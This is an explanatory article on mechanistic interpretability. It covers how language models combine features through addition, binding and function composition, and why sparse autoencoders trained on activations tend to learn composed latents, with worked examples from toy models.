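# Compositional features in language models: how concepts that fire together combine, and why composed computations are hard to read out

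## What features are, and three ways they can combine

A feature is a concept or variable that a neural network represents internally, such as "written in French", "mentions a dog" or "red". Most sentences involve many concepts at once, so a language model has to combine features. Researchers who work on compositional features study how the model does this and how much of the combining they can recover from its internal numbers. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts and steps that a person can follow.

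### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks) and outputs new tokens one at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of alternating attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers process the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

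At each token position, the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a fixed vector for the token itself. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the residual stream at any depth as the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. By the middle layers, the vector at the word "triangle" can therefore encode more than the word itself, such as the fact that the triangle is red, which an attention layer copied from the previous token.

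### Features as directions

The numbers inside a network while it processes a text are its activations. Looking for concepts in them one neuron at a time works badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and when several features are present the network adds up their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. In the classic example from word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen".

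Written out, the activation vector $x$ is

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength (zero if the feature is absent) and $b$ is a constant offset. On any one token nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. The linearity covers only this last step. Working out that a sentence is sarcastic may take a lot of nonlinear computation, and the hypothesis concerns how the network stores the answer once it has one.

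If all the directions were at right angles, the inner product of $x - b$ with $d_i$ would read off feature $i$ without any contribution from the others. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on synthetic data can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only almost at right angles. This is called superposition. It causes interference, because a feature that is on also looks like several other features being slightly on. When features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, interference does little harm, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of it.

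The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, which the first raises by one and the second lowers by one. The positive part of $h$ gives the first feature, and the negative part gives the second. This readout is exact when at most one feature is on, but when both are on, $h$ is zero and both look absent. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$, so for features that fire on one token in a hundred, the readout fails on one token in ten thousand. The nonlinearity matters because a linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are. The survey also places three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Any one of them can be recovered perfectly when it fires alone,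 but if all three fire equally, their sum is the zero vector, which no method can distinguish from none of them firing.

These cases are constructed, and in thousands of dimensions two given features will seldom interfere this much. But they illustrate a problem for composition. Superposition usually causes little interference because features rarely fire together, and features have to fire together to combine.

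It remains unclear how well this account describes large models. Elhage and Hume's group warned that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks to real ones. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some deep sense made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they leaned somewhat towards the first view because they found similar features in different models.

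### Sparse autoencoders, latents and L0

In a trained model both the directions and the strengths are unknown. The standard tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on a large sample of the model's activations. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of non-negative numbers:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b) + b_e\big)$$

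Here $W_e$ is a learned matrix, $b$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The decoder has the same form as the hypothesis about features, and deliberately so. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss with two terms. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, it is

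$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else. The penalty makes the problem solvable, because the SAE has to infer a long list of strengths from a shorter vector, and this is feasible only if most of the strengths are zero.

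The loss does not measure meaning or how the model later uses the activation. People or other language models label each unit afterwards by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly and guessing what those texts share. Many of the guesses are convincing. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized production model that Anthropic released in 2024, and found units for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and transit infrastructure. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the units never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

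Many researchers call the units of an SAE latents, to distinguish them from features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) defines a feature as a concept that the model really operates on, and a latent as a direction that an SAE has learned, which may or may not encode a feature. Anthropic's papers mostly use "feature" for both, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defends this choice on the ground that the word better captures the computational role of the units in its own dictionaries. The distinction matters for composition because the training objective influences how latents divide up concepts. Shi and colleagues point out that representing a conjunction with a single latent requires fewer active latents than using one for each property. An SAE may therefore learn a "red triangle" latent even where the model itself stores red and triangle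 separately.

A latent is active on a token when its value is above zero. The latents active on a token, or on the tokens of a phrase, form its active set. The number of latents in this set is the L0, which researchers usually report as an average per token. The SAE experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) use dictionaries of about 16,000 latents at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with the dictionary at each layer chosen to have an L0 as close as possible to 100. Someone who inspects one token at one layer therefore gets about a hundred labels.

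### Intervening, and what counts as a circuit

Labels are based on observation, and a latent can track a concept perfectly without the model using it. Researchers test for use by intervening on the latent. In ablation, they set it to zero by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation vector, then run the rest of the network on the altered vector. In steering, they raise it by adding a multiple of $d_i$. If ablating a supposed "French" latent makes French continuations less likely and steering with it makes them more likely, the direction affects the output in the way the label suggests.

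Ablation and steering act on one latent or a handful. A circuit is larger, consisting of a set of features and the causal connections through which they carry out a computation. Ameisen and colleagues treat features as building blocks and circuits as the processes by which features interact to produce an output.

Shi and colleagues sort evidence about features into six levels of strength. At the first level, some method can predict the feature from the activations better than chance, and at the second it can do so accurately. The third is recovering the feature's actual direction. The fourth is swapping the reconstruction into the model without changing its behaviour, and the fifth is changing the behaviour through the claimed pathway by ablation or steering. At the sixth, the explanation correctly predicts the results of experiments that were not used to build it. The levels are not a strict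 hierarchy. A feature can be easy to decode while its true direction remains unidentified, and a replacement can preserve the output while computing it by another route.

### Three meanings of "combine"

Researchers use "combine" and "compose" to mean at least three different things, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

**Features can add.** The vector for "red triangle" is roughly the sum of the vectors for red and triangle. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes such a representation as a "bag of features", a collection with no further structure. If features add, a new concept should activate new latents and leave the old ones on. In Bolik and colleagues' example, a shovel does not become less of a shovel because it is yellow, so the set of latents active for "yellow shovel" should be close to the union of the sets for "yellow"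 and "shovel". The same "red" latent should also be active for red circles, red squares and red cars.

Decoding "red" from the activations is weaker evidence of a red feature than it looks. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) imagines a network with one neuron for each coloured shape, such as a red-circle neuron and a red-square neuron. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could detect red by summing the right neurons, yet it would be odd to say this network has a feature for red. A failed union test can mislead in the other direction, because the SAE may be at fault. Some SAEs keep a fixed number of latents active on every input, so a new latent can become active only if another becomes inactive.

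**Features can be bound.** Binding represents which property belongs to which object, in addition to the properties themselves. A picture of a red triangle beside a blue square and a picture of a blue triangle beside a red square both contain red, blue, triangle and square, so a plain sum of those four features gives the same vector for both. Wattenberg and Viégas use the example of a duck perched on a capybara and the reverse. Language models need something like binding to say who loves pie after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", an example from *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025). Proposed mechanisms range from a separate transformation for each role to shared identity tags on tokens that belong together.

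Good evidence for binding comes from experiments that change how items are paired without changing the items themselves. The usual method is the interchange intervention, which runs the model on two inputs, copies chosen internal vectors from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer follows the copied vectors. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applies the same logic to identity tags. The prompt gives two entities, each with an attribute, then asks about one of them. At the position of the question, the experimenters subtract the average vector for "entity from the first pair" and add the average for "entity from the second pair". If the model now gives the other entity's attribute, the vectors were carrying the pairing. The experimenters compute the averages on half of the entities and test on the other half, which guards against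 the vectors merely carrying particular names.

**A model can apply functions in sequence.** To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. This computes $g(f(x))$, where $f$ takes a city to its state and $g$ takes a state to its capital. Unlike red and triangle, the intermediate result, Texas, does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to produce it. Alternatively, the model could skip this step by using a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

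You can't tell from an active "Texas" latent whether the model used the two-step route or a shortcut, because Dallas and Texas appear together in so much text that the latent might activate without contributing to the answer. In the two-step route, the answer depends on the representation of Texas, so replacing it with that of California, while leaving "Dallas" in the prompt, should change the answer to Sacramento. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku and concluded that the two-step route and a shortcut operate side by side.

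A single prompt can require all three. Suppose a model reads "Pete lives in Dallas and Ann lives in Oakland. The capital of Pete's state is". It has to keep several concepts available at once, keep Dallas attached to Pete, and get from Dallas to Austin. An ideal SAE, with one latent per feature, might show Pete, Ann, Dallas, Oakland, Texas, California, capital and Austin all active at the last word. If the two cities in the prompt were swapped, seven of those eight labels could stay the same, with only Austin changing to Sacramento. Neither list would show who lives where, or whether the model used the state to find the capital. The central question about compositional features is therefore what evidence, beyond a list of active latents, would show whether features were added, bound or passed through a sequence of functions.

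## How a network could encode combinations

The code a network uses determines what we can learn about a combination from a list of active latents. Olah compares several possible codes for coloured shapes, using examples from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe.

### One unit per combination, or one per part

A local code has a separate unit for every combination, so ten colours and ten shapes need 100 units. A compositional code has one unit per colour and one per shape, 20 in all, and encodes a red square by switching on two of them. The gap widens with each further property. If there are also ten sizes, the local code needs 1,000 units and the compositional code needs 30. The compositional code also covers combinations that never came up in training, since a network trained on red things and square things already has both units for a red square.

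The advantages of the local code are that it can represent a red circle and a blue square in the same scene without ambiguity, and that a later neuron can respond to any selection of combinations. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. With a local code, this neuron only needs positive weights on the units for the two combinations it should respond to. With a compositional code, no choice of weights works, because the two wanted combinations together use the weights for black, white, circle and triangle once each, and so do the two unwanted ones. The total input is therefore the same for each pair, so the neuron can't be above its threshold for both wanted combinations and below it for both unwanted ones.

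Composition also trades off against superposition. A set of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ possible states. If $n$ features can combine freely, they need $2^n$ states, so $n$ can be at most $m$. If items never combine, each can have its own state, so four neurons can represent 16 coloured shapes, although reading them back takes a nonlinear decoder. A network can have some composition and some superposition when only a few features are on at a time, because most combinations then never occur and their states are free for other uses.

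### The binding problem in numbers

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and took it as evidence that the mind builds its representations out of parts that keep roughly the same meaning wherever they appear. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) points out that most machine-learning work on this challenge tests only whether a model's behaviour is systematic. A model can pass such a test without building its representations this way, so settling the argument requires examining the representations themselves.

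Numbers make the failure of a purely additive code concrete. Let the four coordinates of a vector stand for red, blue, square and triangle:

$$\text{red square} + \text{blue triangle} = (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)$$

$$\text{blue square} + \text{red triangle} = (0,1,1,0) + (1,0,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)$$

No decoder, however powerful, can tell the two scenes apart from this vector. A later neuron for "red and square" would fire for both.

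One remedy is to multiply instead of adding. The tensor product of a colour vector and a shape vector is a grid that contains every entry of the first multiplied by every entry of the second. Take $(1,0)$ for red and for square, and $(0,1)$ for blue and for triangle, with colours as rows and shapes as columns. The two scenes then become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

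Multiplying either grid by the vector for square gives the colour of the square, which is red in the first scene and blue in the second.

This method needs many dimensions. Ten colours and ten shapes need a grid of 100 entries, which is the local code again. Binding two arbitrary vectors of length 1,000 takes a million numbers, so the result no longer fits in the original space. A family of techniques called vector symbolic architectures compresses the grid back to the original length, but the vectors can then be recovered only approximately. Wattenberg and Viégas found mixed evidence that trained networks do anything similar. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave largely negative results, while there were some positive signs in recurrent networks.

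If a network did bind this way, a dictionary of its activations would be hard to use. With $m$ features there are up to $m^2$ products, each with its own direction. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, an SAE might find latents for "inspiring" and for "architecture" but miss "inspiring architecture" because the combination is too rare in its training data. They call such undiscovered structure dark matter. The products the SAE did find would look like many narrow versions of one concept. Bricken and colleagues found something like this in their small model, with one latent for prepositions in scientific text, another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, and none for English prepositions in general. That fits a multiplicative code but is weak evidence for one, because SAEs are trained to keep few latents active, which could produce the same pattern.

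### Slots and echoes

A cheaper way to keep objects apart is to give each one a slot. If $x$ describes the first object and $y$ the second, the network can store

$$r = Ax + By$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two fixed matrices. In the simplest case $A$ copies its input into the first four coordinates of a longer vector and $B$ copies its input into the last four. The two scenes are then $(1,0,1,0,0,1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,0,1,0,0,1)$, which differ. For ten colours, ten shapes and two objects this takes 40 directions, and the count grows with the number of slots instead of the number of combinations. The slots don't need separate coordinates either. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of a large space, the rotated features will be nearly at right angles to one another, so the slots can themselves be in superposition.

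Attention heads in transformers do something similar. Each head reads a vector at one position, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result at another position. Wattenberg and Viégas call the analogy suggestive but inexact, because a single head's matrix can pass on only part of the vector, and different heads are not guaranteed to write in nearly orthogonal directions.

An SAE trained on such a network can learn the same concept twice. Suppose the activations have the form $x + Ay$, where $x$ and $y$ are each a sparse sum of the same $m$ features. The SAE will probably find $2m$ directions, $v_1$ to $v_m$ and $Av_1$ to $Av_m$, and its output won't show that $v_5$ and $Av_5$ represent one concept in two slots. Wattenberg and Viégas call the copies echo features. Nested structures would produce more of them.

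Echoes could also make interventions fail. In Wattenberg and Viégas's hypothetical case, a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one, so toxicity has a direction $v$ for the current token and an echo $Av$ for the previous token. A probe trained at the last token of each prompt, usually a harmless function word, will find $Av$ and may predict toxic continuations well. But if the model relies more on $v$ to choose the next word, subtracting $Av$ will change little, and the best intervention will be a mixture of $v$ and $Av$ that has to be found by experiment. Several groups have reported that the best direction for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for steering it. Echoes are only one possible reason, since a probe can also pick up correlations that have no effect on the output.

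One could test this account by looking for a single linear map that pairs up a large share of the seemingly redundant latents in a dictionary. Such a map would be strong evidence for slots and would help organise the dictionary.

### References between tokens

A transformer has a vector at every token position, so it can also record that two things belong together without putting both into one vector. It could store the related token's position as a pointer, much as a program stores a memory address, or it could give both tokens the same identity tag. In the tag mechanism that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, tokens $t_1$ and $t_2$ are bound when $A_{\text{id}}t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}t_2$ for a particular matrix $A_{\text{id}}$.

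A network needs only as many tags as there are objects in the current text. But tags are the hardest case for a dictionary. A tag matters only in whether it matches another tag, so the vector for "Pete's tag" could be different in every prompt. An SAE learns directions that recur across many texts, and effectively random tags wouldn't provide any. Even if a latent did respond to a tag, its top-activating texts would have no topic in common. A researcher has to compare pairs of positions to see the binding, and Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on the differences between token vectors.

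### Computing a conjunction

Storing a combination is one problem. Computing something that depends on it is another, and the simplest case is a logical AND. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, a single neuron does it:

$$\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

The sum inside is $-1$ when both are off, $0$ when one is on and $1$ when both are on, so the output is 1 only in the last case. A "red and square" neuron like this solves the binding problem only if it acts where only one object's features are present, for instance at the token "square" after attention has copied in "red". If the features of two objects are already in the same sum, the neuron fires even when one object is red and the other is square.

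With one neuron per pair, a network would need 499,500 neurons to cover every pair of 1,000 features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that far fewer are enough if only a few features are on at once. In its construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are on. The average output of the neurons that read both red and square then indicates whether both are on.

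For example, if a network has 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 5%, then about 25 neurons read both features in any given pair. When only red and square are on, all 25 neurons that read both output 1, so their average is 1. When only red and dog are on, about one in twenty of those 25 neurons fires, because only those that also read dog do, and the average is about 0.05 instead of 0. The 10,000 neurons thus give approximate values for half a million conjunctions. No neuron stands for any one conjunction, and someone looking at the neurons one by one would see only units that respond to many unrelated pairs.

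Individual pairs will do better or worse than these averages, and the theorem covers the worst case by making the layer wider. When each feature arrives on its own input, the required width grows only as a power of $\log m$. When the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ (the paper's abstract gives a more cautious $m^{2/3}$). These growth rates apply to very large $m$. As Shi and colleagues note, the factor $\log^8 m$ in the first bound is about 25 billion for a million features, taking logarithms to base 2. An error tolerance of 0.1 multiplies that by a hundred, to 2.5 trillion neurons, while using one neuron per pair would need only half a trillion. The theorem therefore establishes how the required width scales, but it is little help in estimating the width a real model would need.

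Hänni and colleagues draw two conclusions that bear on reading activations. The first is that a later layer can't always compute with features that linear probes separate perfectly. Even if one probe separates "red" from "not red" and another separates "square" from "not square", there may be no MLP layer that can make "red and square" linearly separable. This can happen because perfect separation allows the gap between on and off to be arbitrarily small. They therefore require the readout to be within a small error $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1 on every input. Their deeper networks include layers that only round values back towards 0 or 1 before errors accumulate.

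A sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. A probe for "red and square" can therefore succeed on a layer that never learned to compute it, so the probe's success is poor evidence that the model uses the conjunction. *Compressed Computation (2025)*, which studies the same all-pairs task in a toy model, treats the readout as a stand-in for a probe or for later layers that need many of the ANDs, though a given model may not have such layers.

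### How many conjunctions a layer can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to derive a lower bound on the size of a network that computes a chosen list of $m'$ conjunctions, with inputs and outputs both in superposition. The same $m'$ conjunctions can be listed in $m'!$ orders, and each order is a different function from inputs to outputs. An architecture that can be set to compute any of these functions needs enough parameters to hold the roughly $m' \log m'$ bits that specify which one. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, so if the depth and the number of bits per weight are fixed, $n^2$ must be at least of the order of $m' \log m'$.

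Equivalently, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ conjunctions. For 1,000 neurons that is about 100,000, ignoring constant factors. If the neurons only had to store sparse features, without computing anything from them, the number of features could grow exponentially with $n$. Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit, using about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons for $m'$ conjunctions.

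Adler and Shavit's bound is compatible with the result of Hänni and colleagues, whose single layer computes all the pairs with fewer neurons than the bound allows. That layer always computes the same complete set, so it uses no parameters to specify which conjunctions it computes or where each one goes. Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of conjunctions, and that a single specialised function may need much less. A language model is probably closer to the arbitrary list, because it has particular uses for "New" followed by "York" and none for most other pairs.

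It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues recount a series of experiments on a related task, in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. In the first experiment, the network did better than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. A later study found that this advantage came from a linear term that the setup had mixed into the target as a side effect, and that it vanished without that term. With a clean target and squared error as the loss, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the others. It shared neurons among inputs only when the loss penalized large errors more heavily. With a fourth-power loss, each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve inputs. So a network can learn to compute in superposition,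 at least in this toy task, but whether it does depends on a modest change in the objective.

### What separate features leave unlearned

A network can have clean, separate features for colour and shape and still handle new combinations of them incorrectly. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) proved in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* that this often happens in one class of models.

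Their theorem covers kernel models, in which training adjusts only a linear readout on top of a fixed representation. Wide neural networks behave approximately like this under some conditions. The representation has to be compositionally structured, meaning that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as close to a red square as to a blue circle. The output for a new input is then always a sum of values, one for each component and one for each partial combination that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. With two components, the model's output on a training example is

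$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

The last term lets the model fit any training data. A pair that was not in the training data has no such term, so only $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$ remains.

This rules out some simple reasoning. Suppose items A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to judge whether two items match after seeing only some of the pairs. For unseen pairs, it would need high values for (A, B) and (D, E) and low values for (A, E) and (D, B). But the values in each set add up to the same total, $f_1(A) + f_1(D) + f_2(B) + f_2(E)$, so the model fails at this task for the same reason as the neuron for black circles and white triangles. Ranking the items is possible, because $f_1$ can be an item's rank and $f_2$ can be the negative of its rank.

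A network could get around the limit by first learning a feature for the group that each item belongs to. The pair "first group, first group" did occur in training, even if (A, B) never did. Kernel models can't do this, because their representation is fixed. This generalisation depends on function composition, and you couldn't tell from a list of clean latents for the individual items whether the network had learned the intermediate step.

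Models can also fail on tasks that additivity allows. One of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks is to add two hidden numbers after training only on pairs in which one of them is zero. If the representation also encodes the pair as a unit, the readout stores some of each training answer in that part, which doesn't help with new pairs. With a weight of 0.4 on each component and 0.2 on the pair, their formula gives two thirds of the correct sum, so the model would answer 4 for 3 plus 3. In another task, a context signal determines which of two features matters. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and the models got either all or none of the new combinations right, depending on depth and nonlinearity.

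Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on image versions of these tasks made similar errors. They compressed the sums, and in the hardest context task they scored below chance on new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models, and their theory gives no quantitative bounds for deep networks. But it weakens the inference that a network with separate features will generalise reliably, because generalisation also depends on the training data and the weight given to each conjunction.

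### The strong feature hypothesis

Most of these proposals assume that what a network knows can be written as a set of features, each with a direction. Smith (2024) questions this assumption in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*. He separates a weak claim, that networks represent some things as directions, from a strong claim, that they represent everything this way, and considers the weak claim well supported. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong claim with the idea that people can understand each direction's meaning in isolation. If this hypothesis were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and one could check the model for safety by going through the catalogue.

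Smith's argument rests partly on the familiar worry that an SAE may learn combinations where the model stores only the parts. A larger dictionary doesn't fix this, since in the limit it could hold one latent for every data point. Smith compares this to a Borges story in which a character gives every number its own name and so misses the point of a number system. He also notes that some internal variables, such as a loop counter in a program, have no meaning outside the computation they serve. A researcher who looked only at the texts on which such a variable was active would struggle to label it.

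His other argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, yet the reasons for that choice may not be stored in any single place. Smith concedes he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. The example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit.

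Several replies asked what evidence could decide the matter. One commenter thought current methods can't distinguish a model without a full set of linear features from a model whose features are linear but unintelligible to people. Smith answered that a counterexample would be a structure with a clear function that doesn't fit the feature hypothesis, and he cited *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear (2024)* as showing that not all features are one-dimensional. He added that proponents could always rescue the hypothesis by loosening the definition of a feature. Another commenter suggested that MLP layers, being nonlinear, were already a counterexample. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but said work on toy models had led people to hope that MLPs mostly manipulate linear features and that the remainder behaves like noise.

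One commenter used composition to defend the idea that features are directions. If a layer has to combine several things and also make decisions about them, the commenter argued, it helps to keep them in distinguishable subspaces, and each decision boundary has a direction perpendicular to it. The commenter called this a loose optimality argument, not a guarantee. Smith replied that the question was ultimately empirical, and that the best reason to believe in linear features was the number of robust examples people had found.

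In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have made a better title. He now thought one objection was fatal to any version that gives each feature its own meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. He regards a version that treats directions as the model's internal format, without assuming that people can interpret them, as more defensible, though he doubts that too. He still finds SAEs useful for exploration because they approximate what a model does. On that view, a "red triangle" latent is a starting point, and its meaning depends on what the rest of the network does with it.

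## Toy models: what a sparse autoencoder learns when the true features are known

It is hard to tell whether a "red triangle" latent comes from the language model or from the SAE's training objective, because nobody knows the model's true features. With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the true feature directions, adds them up in known combinations, trains an SAE on the sums and compares its latents with those directions.

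A latent that matches a feature should point in the feature's direction and fire when the feature is present, but researchers mostly score only the direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked both, using a toy network that packed 22 features into eight dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features had a latent that pointed almost exactly in the feature's direction but never fired when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 did. Part of the cause is that two features can point in opposite directions. The usual score ignores the sign, so one latent counts as a match for both features although it can fire for only one. Bal could still steer the other feature through that latent. A small check on GPT-2 found 1 silent latent among 7 matches, too few to estimate a rate.

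### Why sparsity favours composed latents

Let $r$ and $t$ be the directions for red and triangle, at right angles and of length one, and let the activation be $r + t$. An SAE can rebuild it from two latents or from one:

$$r + t = 1\cdot r + 1\cdot t \qquad \text{L1 penalty } 1 + 1 = 2$$

$$r + t = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{r+t}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{L1 penalty } \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is about 30% lower with the single "red triangle" latent than with separate latents. The gap grows with the number of properties. For four properties at strength one, the penalty is 4 with separate latents and 2 with a single latent.

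Many newer SAEs have no L1 penalty. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. A composed latent takes one of the $k$ places instead of two, so the SAE can use the free place for another latent that reduces its error. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove for a pair of latents that both L1 and TopK sparsity favor the merged solution when the reconstruction is equally good.

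That condition is strict, because one fixed direction can rebuild both properties exactly only if their strengths keep the same ratio. Suppose red has strength 1 and triangle 0.5. An SAE with latents for "red triangle" and "red" can use the first for the 0.5 that both properties share and the second for the remaining 0.5 of red. The L1 penalty is then $0.71 + 0.5 = 1.21$, against 1.5 for separate red and triangle latents. L1 therefore still favours a composed latent, but both options use two active latents, so a TopK SAE gains nothing from the composed latent on this token.

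### Dictionary size and the frequency of each pair

On the same data, an SAE can learn either parts or pairs, depending on how many latents the experimenter provides. With ten colours and ten shapes, an SAE with 20 latents can rebuild every coloured shape from its parts, whereas 20 pair latents would leave 80 of the 100 pairs without their own latent. With 100 latents, the SAE can have one for each pair, which lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41.

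An SAE with a few spare latents should use them for the most common pairs. If the dictionary already has latents for "red" and "triangle", adding a "red triangle" latent reduces the penalty by about 0.59 each time a red triangle appears. The average reduction is 0.0059 per token for a pair that appears on one token in a hundred, and a hundredth of that for a pair that appears on one in ten thousand. Since some word combinations are vastly more common than others, a dictionary for a language model would probably have composed latents for frequent combinations and represent the rest with separate latents for each part.

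With enough latents, an SAE can also divide a single feature, so that one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Researchers call this feature splitting. It can be harmless, as when a latent for words starting with L becomes one for capital L and one for lower-case l. But splitting doesn't show that the model makes the finer distinction. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and co-authors on data drawn from only two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 latents, constructed at random without using the data, had a lower combined loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

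### Colours and shapes in two dimensions

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested composition in about the smallest setting that allows it. Each input had one feature from each of two pairs, for example red or blue and triangle or square. All four combinations were equally common. A small network learned to compress the four feature values into two hidden dimensions and reconstruct them. It put red and blue at opposite ends of one axis and triangle and square at opposite ends of the other, so the true features lay along the axes and the four combinations along the diagonals. The researchers then trained SAEs on the two hidden values and examined which directions the latents pointed in.

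In the first version, the two features in an input always had equal strength. The SAEs mostly learned the pairs, and only one of the five runs shown found even one true feature. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this version is a poor test, because the data contain only four perfect pairs. The second version drew the two strengths independently. That should have made the separate features easier to find, but the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly at nearly every learning rate and penalty weight. Some runs with a high learning rate and a low penalty found true features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss by learning pairs.

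The penalty can account for this. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, rebuilding the data from the true features costs 1.00 on average and rebuilding it from the diagonals costs 0.94. (With equal strengths, the diagonals cost only 0.71.)

The experimenters then showed the SAEs single features 75% of the time and pairs 25% of the time. More SAEs found the true features, but many still didn't, and no choice of learning rate and L1 penalty reliably fixed this. The L1 penalty probably doesn't fully explain these failures. A dictionary of diagonals has to represent red alone by adding "red triangle" and "red square" so that triangle and square cancel, which gives an L1 penalty of 1.41 instead of 1. Averaged over the new mixture, the penalty is about 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals. An SAE that still learned the diagonals had most likely settled into a worse solution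 during training.

Penalizing the cosine similarity between latents, which measures how closely two directions align, didn't help because the diagonals are at the same angles to one another as the axes are. A variant using absolute values either gave the same result or made some latents collapse onto each other.

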